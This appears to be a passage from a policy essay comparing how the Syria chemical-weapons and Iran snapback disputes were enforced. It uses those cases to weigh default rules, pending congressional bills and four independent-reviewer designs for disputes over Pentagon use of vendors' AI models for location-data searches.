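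Under the 2021 decision, Syria would recover its rights only after completing every required measure. That made little sense for a government that had inherited hidden weapons from its enemy and was helping to find them. In November 2025 the Conference therefore let the Executive Council restore the rights after considering "any progress made", and added that this set no precedent (OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025)). The Council restored them by consensus on July 9, 2026, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*.

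### The inspection nobody has requested

The Convention has an older tool that no member can veto either. Under Article IX, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote to do so within 12 hours.

The treaty also lets the inspected country protect secrets by covering equipment, logging off computers and negotiating which rooms inspectors enter, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to answer the accusation in some other way. No country has requested such an inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997.

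Much of the reason seems to be that an accuser has more to lose than to gain. The inspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives, and can then take up to 108 hours to let it inside the site, about five days in all. The team can watch the exits in the meantime, but the country may already have moved a small stock of weapons. If a government thinks there is a 60% chance that a site hides weapons, and that inspectors would find them half the time, it should expect only a 30% chance that an inspection will find any.

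Chance that inspectors find weapons: 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%

Chance that they find nothing: 70%

Chance that weapons were there anyway, if they find nothing: 0.3 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 43%

A clean inspection should lower the accuser's suspicion only from 60% to 43%, but the accused would present it as proof of innocence. The accuser might also expose an intelligence source by choosing the site, and could expect a demand to inspect one of its own factories in return. In Syria, inspectors would also have had to cross a war zone.

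Disuse probably makes this worse, because after almost three decades a request would look like an extraordinary accusation. Governments choose milder steps instead. After someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent in 2020, 45 countries sent Russia formal questions under the same article, and Russia answered with questions of its own.

### Sixty-five days

Under the Iran deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from the Security Council's sanctions. If Iran later broke those limits, Russia or China could veto any attempt to restore the sanctions. The negotiators' solution, known as "snapback", was to have the Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, rather than on whether to restore them.

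Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union were the members of the deal and sat on its Joint Commission. The commission could extend the early deadlines by consensus, but without extensions a dispute could run as follows.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | A member complains to the Joint Commission |
| 1–15 | The commission tries to resolve the complaint |
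| 16–30 | Foreign ministers consider it, or a three-person advisory board gives a non-binding opinion, or both |
| 31–35 | The commission considers the board's opinion |
| 35 | A complainant who is still dissatisfied can notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance" |
| 45 | If nobody has proposed a resolution to continue sanctions relief, the Council's president must do so |
| 65 | The old sanctions return unless the Council has adopted that resolution |

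No one in this procedure had to find that Iran broke the deal. The complainant alone judged whether the problem was "significant", and the advisory board couldn't overrule that judgment. Britain, France or the United States could then veto the resolution to continue sanctions relief, so the veto favored the complainant rather than Iran.

The clause gave Iran much less. Iran could also notify the Council of a violation, but it had little to gain because the only automatic response was to restore sanctions on Iran. Its remedy was to stop keeping its own commitments. It also declared that it would treat a return of sanctions as grounds for doing so, so using snapback would probably end the deal.

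### Washington tries first

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, in a memorandum whose title began "Ceasing U.S. Participation". In August 2020 his administration notified the Council of Iran's significant non-performance of its commitments. It argued that the United States could still use the clause because the Council's 2015 resolution listed it as a participant.

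The resolution gave the argument some support, since it named the participants and contained no procedure for removing one. But other governments would have had to accept that a country could leave an agreement and keep the strongest enforcement right it provided. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members objected in writing, and the Council's president declined to act. Washington announced in September that the sanctions were back, but the UN Secretary-General said he couldn't proceed while their status was uncertain, and other countries carried on as before. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

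So the clause wasn't quite automatic. It removed the vote on whether Iran had broken the deal, but people still had to agree on who could invoke the clause.

### The Europeans succeed

Britain, France and Germany complained to the Joint Commission in January 2020, after Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in response to the American withdrawal. The commission extended its deadline and never resolved the complaint. The three governments notified the Security Council on August 28, 2025, two months after the IAEA Board had found Iran in non-compliance. They had to act before the clause expired in October. They offered to delay if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington, but the two sides didn't reach an agreement.

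On September 19 the Council voted on a resolution to continue the relief. South Korea, that month's president, submitted it as the clause required. The resolution received four votes for and nine against, with two abstentions, according to CGTN's *UN Security Council fails to extend Iran sanctions relief* (2025). A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin a week later. Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) reported that the sanctions were due back at 8 p.m. New York time on September 27.

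A Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto. Suppose the 15 governments had held the same opinions but faced the ordinary question of whether to impose sanctions.

| Question | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the relief? (the actual vote) | 4 | 9 | 2 | Fails, so sanctions return |
| Restore the sanctions? (hypothetical) | 9 | 4, including Russia and China | 2 | Vetoed, so relief continues |

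The Western powers didn't even need their vetoes, because Russia and China were five votes short.

### Sanctions that two permanent members don't recognise

Iran's president called the outcome "unfair, unjust and illegal", according to Fox News. His argument about fairness is strong because the United States left the deal first, restored its sanctions while Iran was still keeping to the limits, and later joined Israel in bombing the sites that inspectors were supposed to check.

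Russia's legal argument is weaker. Before the September 19 vote, Russia told the Council that there were no grounds for snapback and called the three European governments "chronic violators" of the deal (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). But the Council's resolution required only that a participant believe there was significant non-performance, and did not say that a participant with a poor record lost the right to complain. The better objection is that the Europeans skipped part of the dispute procedure by relying on a complaint more than five years old. They can reply that more talks would have changed little, because everyone had been negotiating the dispute throughout those years.

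This time the UN's staff accepted the notification and put the list of sanctioned people and companies back on the UN website. Russia and China maintain that snapback never happened and that the Council's work on Iran's nuclear programme ended when the 2015 resolution expired. In June 2026 they tried to stop the Council from holding a meeting on the sanctions but lost the vote 11 to 2, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. They couldn't veto the meeting because the veto doesn't apply to procedural votes.

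They have been much more successful at obstructing enforcement. Snapback also revived a committee to oversee the sanctions and authorised a panel of experts to report violations. The Secretary-General proposed experts, but they were never approved, and sanctions committees normally decide by consensus. Russia and China then vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate on September 17, 2026. The vote was 11 to 2, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The sanctions stay in force without a further vote, but the panel that would have monitored them needed one to continue, as the joint mechanism on Syria did in 2017.

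One possible replacement is a monitoring team run by Western governments, like the one set up after Russia ended UN monitoring of North Korea in 2024. Such a team could collect the same evidence, but Russia and China would have an easy reason to ignore it because Iran's accusers would be running the team.

### What each design cost

In Syria, governments changed who decided whether a violation had occurred but kept the order of accusation, investigation, finding and penalty. Assad's government had chances to respond at each stage, and the process took years. Under the Iran deal, governments instead changed what happened if they couldn't agree, and got a result in 30 days without any investigation of their own.

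The losing side rejected both results, but the rejection mattered less in Syria's case because the OPCW could carry out its penalty alone. Its staff stopped counting Syria's vote, and Russia could complain but couldn't prevent it. The sanctions on Iran, however, depend on customs officers, banks and arms exporters in many countries to apply them. Two of the countries that refuse to recognise these sanctions are permanent members of the Security Council and important partners of Iran.

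The Syrian process also produced a finding that a later government could accept. Syria's new leaders opened their archives to the same team that Assad had shut out, and regained their vote by consensus. This happened only after a change of government, so it is little evidence of how Assad would eventually have behaved. With Iran, there is no agreed finding for a future government to answer, and Russia and China dispute the legal basis of everything that followed. But the Syrian process also broke the OPCW's habit of consensus, and its members now vote on matters they used to settle quietly, including a budget that passed 99 to 27 in 2018.

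### Choosing a default for a contract

A contract for an AI model also has a default for when no ruling is made, whether or not its drafters thought about it. Suppose a vendor and an agency agree to send disputes to a panel on which each appoints a member, and the agency never appoints one. If the disputed searches of location data continue until the panel rules, the agency can keep running them by leaving its seat empty. If the searches must stop after 30 days unless the panel allows them, the agency has a reason to fill its seat quickly.

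The earlier formula can help choose between these rules if H and C measure harm per day of waiting. Suppose a search that breaks the contract does four units of harm a day, and suspending a permitted one does one unit. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, so suspending searches during the wait does less harm on average if more than 20% of complaints turn out to be justified.

| Justified complaints | Expected daily harm if the searches continue | Expected daily cost if they stop | Better default |
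|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 0.6 | Stop |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.9 | Continue |

But the default itself affects this share. If a vendor can stop the use by complaining and risks nothing by doing so, it will make weaker complaints, and a rule that was sensible at 40% becomes a bad one at 10%. The Iran deal discouraged frivolous complaints, but also justified ones, by making snapback so destructive that the Europeans waited more than five years to use it. A contract could instead suspend only the disputed kind of search, which keeps C low for the agency, and make a vendor that complains without good grounds pay for the interruption.

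The drafters would also have to state exactly who can complain, including whether a vendor still can after it stops supplying new models. An investigator's mandate should continue until both sides agree to end it; otherwise, the party under investigation can wait for it to expire.

Even a well-chosen default needs someone able to apply it, and on a classified network that would be the agency's own staff.

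## How a third party could work in an AI contract

Someone outside the agency would have to tell those staff to stop, and the staff would need a reason to obey. The published AI contracts don't name anyone to do this. Most of the proposals that followed the Pentagon's break with Anthropic don't either, because they focus on writing clearer limits.

### Should Congress write the limits itself?

A week before the break, Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that Congress should set such limits, rather than leaving a defence secretary and a chief executive to negotiate them. Nobody would want Lockheed Martin to choose the missions of an F-35 it had sold to the military. Unlike a company's refusal to sell, a statute would still constrain the Pentagon after a change of vendor or president.

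Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed such a statute in March. Her bill, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis". The ban would apply "regardless of the origin of the data used".

This wording would settle most of the argument about the location search. It covers purchased data and protects everyone in the country, including the foreigners OpenAI's contract leaves out. An agency that searches a whole city's records can't have an individual reason for each resident. Its lawyers might still argue that suspicion about one building justifies looking up everyone who went there, and the bill names nobody outside the Pentagon to judge that argument. Agencies can also stretch the words of a statute, as the NSA did with "relevant".

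The most likely route into law is the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Slotkin expected the Senate version to include her text, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. But Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the committee mostly followed a bill by two other Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which is less specific about domestic surveillance. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Slotkin's text uses the same four verbs, so the committee may have kept her list and loosened the conditions around it.

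The Senate bill then stalled when a vote to begin debate failed on July 14, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its own version, which Cooper and Burke compared with the Senate committee's text in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). A week later, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress was still asking for guardrails in the final law.

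Other members of Congress have proposed records and approvals that could help someone judge an AI use afterwards. MeriTalk describes a bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, and Senator Adam Schiff's office summarises his Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act in *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026). Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that three House members introduced a bipartisan bill on AI weapons.

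| Proposal (2026) | Author | What it would give a reviewer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Written reasons for any waiver of the weapons limit | Introduced March 17 |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | A senior official's approval of "high-consequence actions" | Introduced June 2 |
| HALO Act | Schiff | Records of how a system chose its targets, and confidential channels for whistleblowers | Introduced June 8 |
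| Senate defence bill | Armed Services Committee | Records of target selection, and a repository of incidents | Vote to begin debate failed July 14 |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs | For five years, a check of AI-generated targets against a source that isn't AI | Introduced July 17 |
| House defence bill | Armed Services Committee | Procedures for identifying the responsible commander | Passed the House by mid-October |

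Most of these records concern weapons. The Senate's repository would hold system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would not include the location search, because the model does what the analyst asks. Schiff's whistleblower channels would help more, because an analyst could report the search anonymously. His bill also restricts purchases of personal data, but according to MeriTalk the restriction covers purchases that violate federal privacy protections, and the agency's purchase might not violate any.

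Existing law has similar gaps. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that the Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days when it waives its policy on autonomous weapons. It doesn't have to give such notice for surveillance. A Pentagon team must also assess major AI systems by January 2028, but a system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, so a tool built for one office of 40 analysts could go unassessed.

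Groups outside Congress have mostly proposed checks before a model is in use. Axios reported in April that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to verify AI systems before the Pentagon awards a contract, and that the Future of Life Institute wants better testing before deployment. The Internet Governance Project wants the law to protect companies from retaliation when they resist unreasonable demands. This would lower C in the earlier formula for a vendor that complains, so vendors would complain more often, but none of these groups proposes who would hear the complaints.

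### Who already combines clearance with independence?

The United States has several kinds of reviewers who can read secret files without taking orders from the people they review, but none was designed for contract disputes.

| Reviewer | Who appoints | Who can remove | What they can see | Do their findings bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon inspector general | President and Senate | President, with 30 days' notice to Congress | Nearly all department records, unless the Secretary blocks a sensitive inquiry | No |
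| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | President and Senate | President, in practice | Classified files on counterterrorism | No |
| Congressional committees | Each chamber | The chamber, or voters | What the executive shares or a subpoena obtains | No, but Congress can change the law or cut funds |
| Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor | President and Senate choose its head, with advice from congressional leaders | Congress | Most agency records, with limits on intelligence files | No |
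| Proxy holders in a foreign-owned firm | The owner, with Pentagon approval | The owner, for narrow reasons and with Pentagon approval | The firm's classified work | Yes, inside the firm |
| Monitors under foreign-investment agreements | Usually the firm, with government approval | Depends on the agreement | What the agreement opens to them | No |

Protection from removal has proved weak. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that President Trump broke the law by dismissing the Pentagon's inspector general and others without notice to Congress. She didn't reinstate them, reasoning that he could give notice and dismiss them again. Trump also removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025, which left it with one member, too few to adopt a report.

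Another problem is that the board's remit covers only efforts against terrorism. If the agency were looking for smugglers or protesters, the board might have no authority to examine the search. Congressional committees have a much wider remit and the president can't dismiss their members, but they have limited staff and usually learn about a secret programme from the agency that runs it.

One of the less familiar, private arrangements applies when a foreign company owns an American firm that does classified work. The Pentagon can require the owner to hand its voting rights to proxy holders, who are US citizens with clearances and no earlier ties to either company. The proxy holders run the business, and the owner keeps a say only in major decisions such as a merger or sale.

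A monitor under a foreign-investment agreement is more like an auditor. The firm typically hires and pays the monitor, but the law requires the government to ensure that the monitor owes the firm no fiduciary duty (a legal duty to put the firm's interests first).

A company can therefore pay for a reviewer it doesn't control. This arrangement protects the government from foreign owners, who accept it because they want classified contracts. A reviewer in an AI contract would have to hold the government to its own promise, so the Pentagon would have much less reason to agree. Still, the contract could borrow the rule on proxy holders and require both sides to approve the reviewer's appointment and any dismissal.

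### Running the location search through four designs

Suppose the agency's analysts ask the model ten questions a day about who visited certain buildings in one city. The questions don't name anyone, but the same 200 people keep appearing in the answers. The contract forbids "tracking", and the parties never agreed whether a single search counts as tracking.

Any reviewer would need a record, which the agency can't alter, of the prompts, the answers, their dates, the office that sent the prompts and the source of the data. The record could replace each name with a code, always using the same code for the same person. If the agency were repeatedly searching for the same 200 people, the reviewer would see that without learning who they were.

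Agencies need much of this record anyway. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells them to adopt AI systems that are "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action.

**A cleared arbitrator** would act only after receiving a complaint. For example, a cleared engineer from the vendor might spot the pattern after 30 days and tell the vendor's cleared lawyer, who files a complaint. The contract would give the agency three days to produce the logs and the arbitrator two more to decide whether to pause searches of this kind. The arbitrator would issue a final ruling within 60 days of the complaint. That ruling would bind both sides and settle what "tracking" means in later disputes.

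Federal law allows an agency to use binding arbitration, but only after the agency's head has issued guidance on it in consultation with the Attorney General. An agency that later regretted the agreement could produce the logs late or say that the arbitrator had no need to know what was in them. The vendor could undermine the process by filing many weak complaints, or it could file none to protect its next contract.

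**An inspector general could report to both sides.** An analyst can call the inspector general's hotline, so the vendor doesn't have to notice a possible violation itself. Suppose the call also comes after 30 days. The inspector general can normally get the logs without the agency's consent, and its lawyers, who don't answer to the Pentagon's general counsel, can form their own view of what counts as "tracking". Its reports now go to the department and Congress, so the contract would have to add the vendor's cleared lawyers as recipients.

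An inspector general's investigation would be slow. The Pentagon's inspector general took about eight months to investigate and report on Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal in 2025, and Hegseth declined to be interviewed. The disputed searches would continue during the inquiry. The Secretary could block the inquiry, and even if it finished, the agency could reject its recommendations. A vendor has fewer ways to obstruct because the inspector general can subpoena its documents, but it could ignore a report that cleared the agency and train its next model to refuse such searches.

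On **a joint panel with a neutral chair**, the agency and the vendor each appoint a member, and the two choose the chair before any dispute arises. The panel reads flagged prompts every month, so it would notice a new pattern after 15 days on average. It meets within a week and can pause the searches by a vote of two to one.

Large construction projects already use standing boards to decide disputes. Under the standard contracts of FIDIC, an international federation of consulting engineers, a board normally has 84 days to decide a dispute. Both sides must then comply, even if one plans to challenge the decision in arbitration. An AI contract could include the same rule, so that a challenge wouldn't delay a pause ordered by the panel.

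The right default rule would keep the agency from leaving its seat empty, but collusion between the agency and the vendor is harder to prevent. If the vendor's member votes with the agency to protect the company's business, the chair loses two to one, and nobody on the panel represents the city's residents. The contract could let the chair order a short pause without a second vote, or send a dissent to the congressional committees.

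**An auditor who reports only facts.** The auditor samples the logs every quarter, so they find a new pattern after 45 days on average and take another 30 days to report it. They might report that analysts ran 750 searches and that most of them returned the same 200 people, but they wouldn't judge whether this was tracking.

In the earlier case with a 30% chance of a violation, a perfect audit could remove all doubt about the facts. It would still leave the 50% chance that the wording covers them:

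1.00 × 0.50 = 50%

This figure is far above the vendor's threshold of 10% and far below the customer's 90%, so the searches would go on. The agency could accept every number in the report and still say that 750 single searches are not tracking. The vendor could misuse the report too, by telling Congress about the 200 people and leaving out a lawful reason for the searches.

| Design | Days until someone notices | Days until a first decision or report | Searches by then | What happens next |
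|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrator | 30 | 5 | 350 | Searches pause if the arbitrator orders it |
| Inspector general | 30 | 240 | 2,700 | The agency decides |
| Joint panel | 15 | 7 | 220 | Searches pause if two members agree |
| Auditor | 45 | 30 | 750 | The agency decides |

The inspector general's eight months come from a single case, and the other times are assumptions. The 30 days for the arbitrator and the inspector general also depend on somebody speaking up, because neither process starts otherwise.

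An auditor who checked every month and could refer a pattern to an arbitrator would avoid that weakness. On the same assumptions, a pause would come after 15 + 5 = 20 days, or 200 searches. The auditor and arbitrator would divide the work much as the IAEA and its Board do, except that the arbitrator wouldn't be a group of governments with their own interests.

### Delay in combat and leaks

Five days is too long to wait in a battle, so a sensible contract would not let an arbitrator pause a weapon that troops were using. Disputes over weapons would have to be reviewed later, using the records that Schiff's bill and the Senate committee's text call for. The House bill on AI weapons exempts missile defence. Searches of Americans' location data can usually wait, so the power to pause could be limited to those searches.

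Some searches are urgent, such as one for a hostage. Slotkin's bill allows no waiver for surveillance, but its section on weapons has a useful model. The Secretary may personally waive the weapons limit for up to a year, but must certify the reasons in writing and notify Congress within five days. An AI contract could let a search go ahead once a named senior official signs a similar statement, which the arbitrator would review afterwards. Frequent use, such as 200 statements a year, would make it hard for the official to claim that every search was an emergency.

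Leaks are a reasonable worry after the A-12 case. An arbitrator and one lawyer for each side would add three readers to a system that analysts, contractors and the vendor's cleared engineers already use. These three could read the coded logs on the agency's premises and give the vendor's executives only the result. Some risk would remain, because a list of buildings can reveal an investigation even when the names are hidden. For the most sensitive foreign intelligence work, a government might reasonably accept only the inspector general.

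### Private power and the government's control of clearances

Critics of vendor control fear that a company could cut off something the country depends on. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* reports this fear about firms that want to sell missile defence by subscription. An arbitrator would partly address this fear, since the vendor could complain but couldn't enforce its own reading of the red line. But the arbitrator, like the vendor, would be unelected, and voters couldn't do much about a bad ruling.

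The contract could let the Secretary overrule the arbitrator by sending a signed statement to the congressional committees. The arbitrator's ruling would then not be fully binding, but an elected government would have the last word, and Congress would learn exactly which promise the Pentagon was breaking. Rozenshtein wants these decisions to go through democratic institutions, and this provision would at least bring the hardest ones to Congress.

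The White House memorandum is a more immediate obstacle because it bars any "commercial entity" from being able to block a use. The arbitrator's order should therefore go to the agency, whose own staff would stop the searches. A private arbitration firm might count as a commercial entity, so a retired judge appointed by the government would be safer. Under the memorandum, vendors also risk termination, so few would complain unless their contract stated that a good-faith complaint doesn't count against them.

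All four designs depend on security clearances, which the executive branch grants and can take away. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance, and judges rarely question a refusal. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at Perkins Coie, a firm that had represented his political opponents. A federal judge struck down the order that May, and the government appealed. An arbitrator who ruled against the Pentagon could expect a similar suspension, and a dispute over location searches could be over before a court restored the clearance.

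A contract can make it less attractive for the government to withdraw an arbitrator's security clearance during a case. The parties could choose the arbitrator and two substitutes in advance, all with clearances from a department other than the customer. If the government still withdrew the arbitrator's clearance, a substitute would take over, and the disputed searches would stop until the substitute was ready.

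A reviewer who favors the agency without being pressured is harder to guard against. Most people who already have high clearances are former officials, and some will hope to work for the government again. A single fixed term would remove the incentive to please whoever controls reappointment. But a retired intelligence lawyer might still consider one search of purchased data ordinary, because the agency's lawyers have said so for years.
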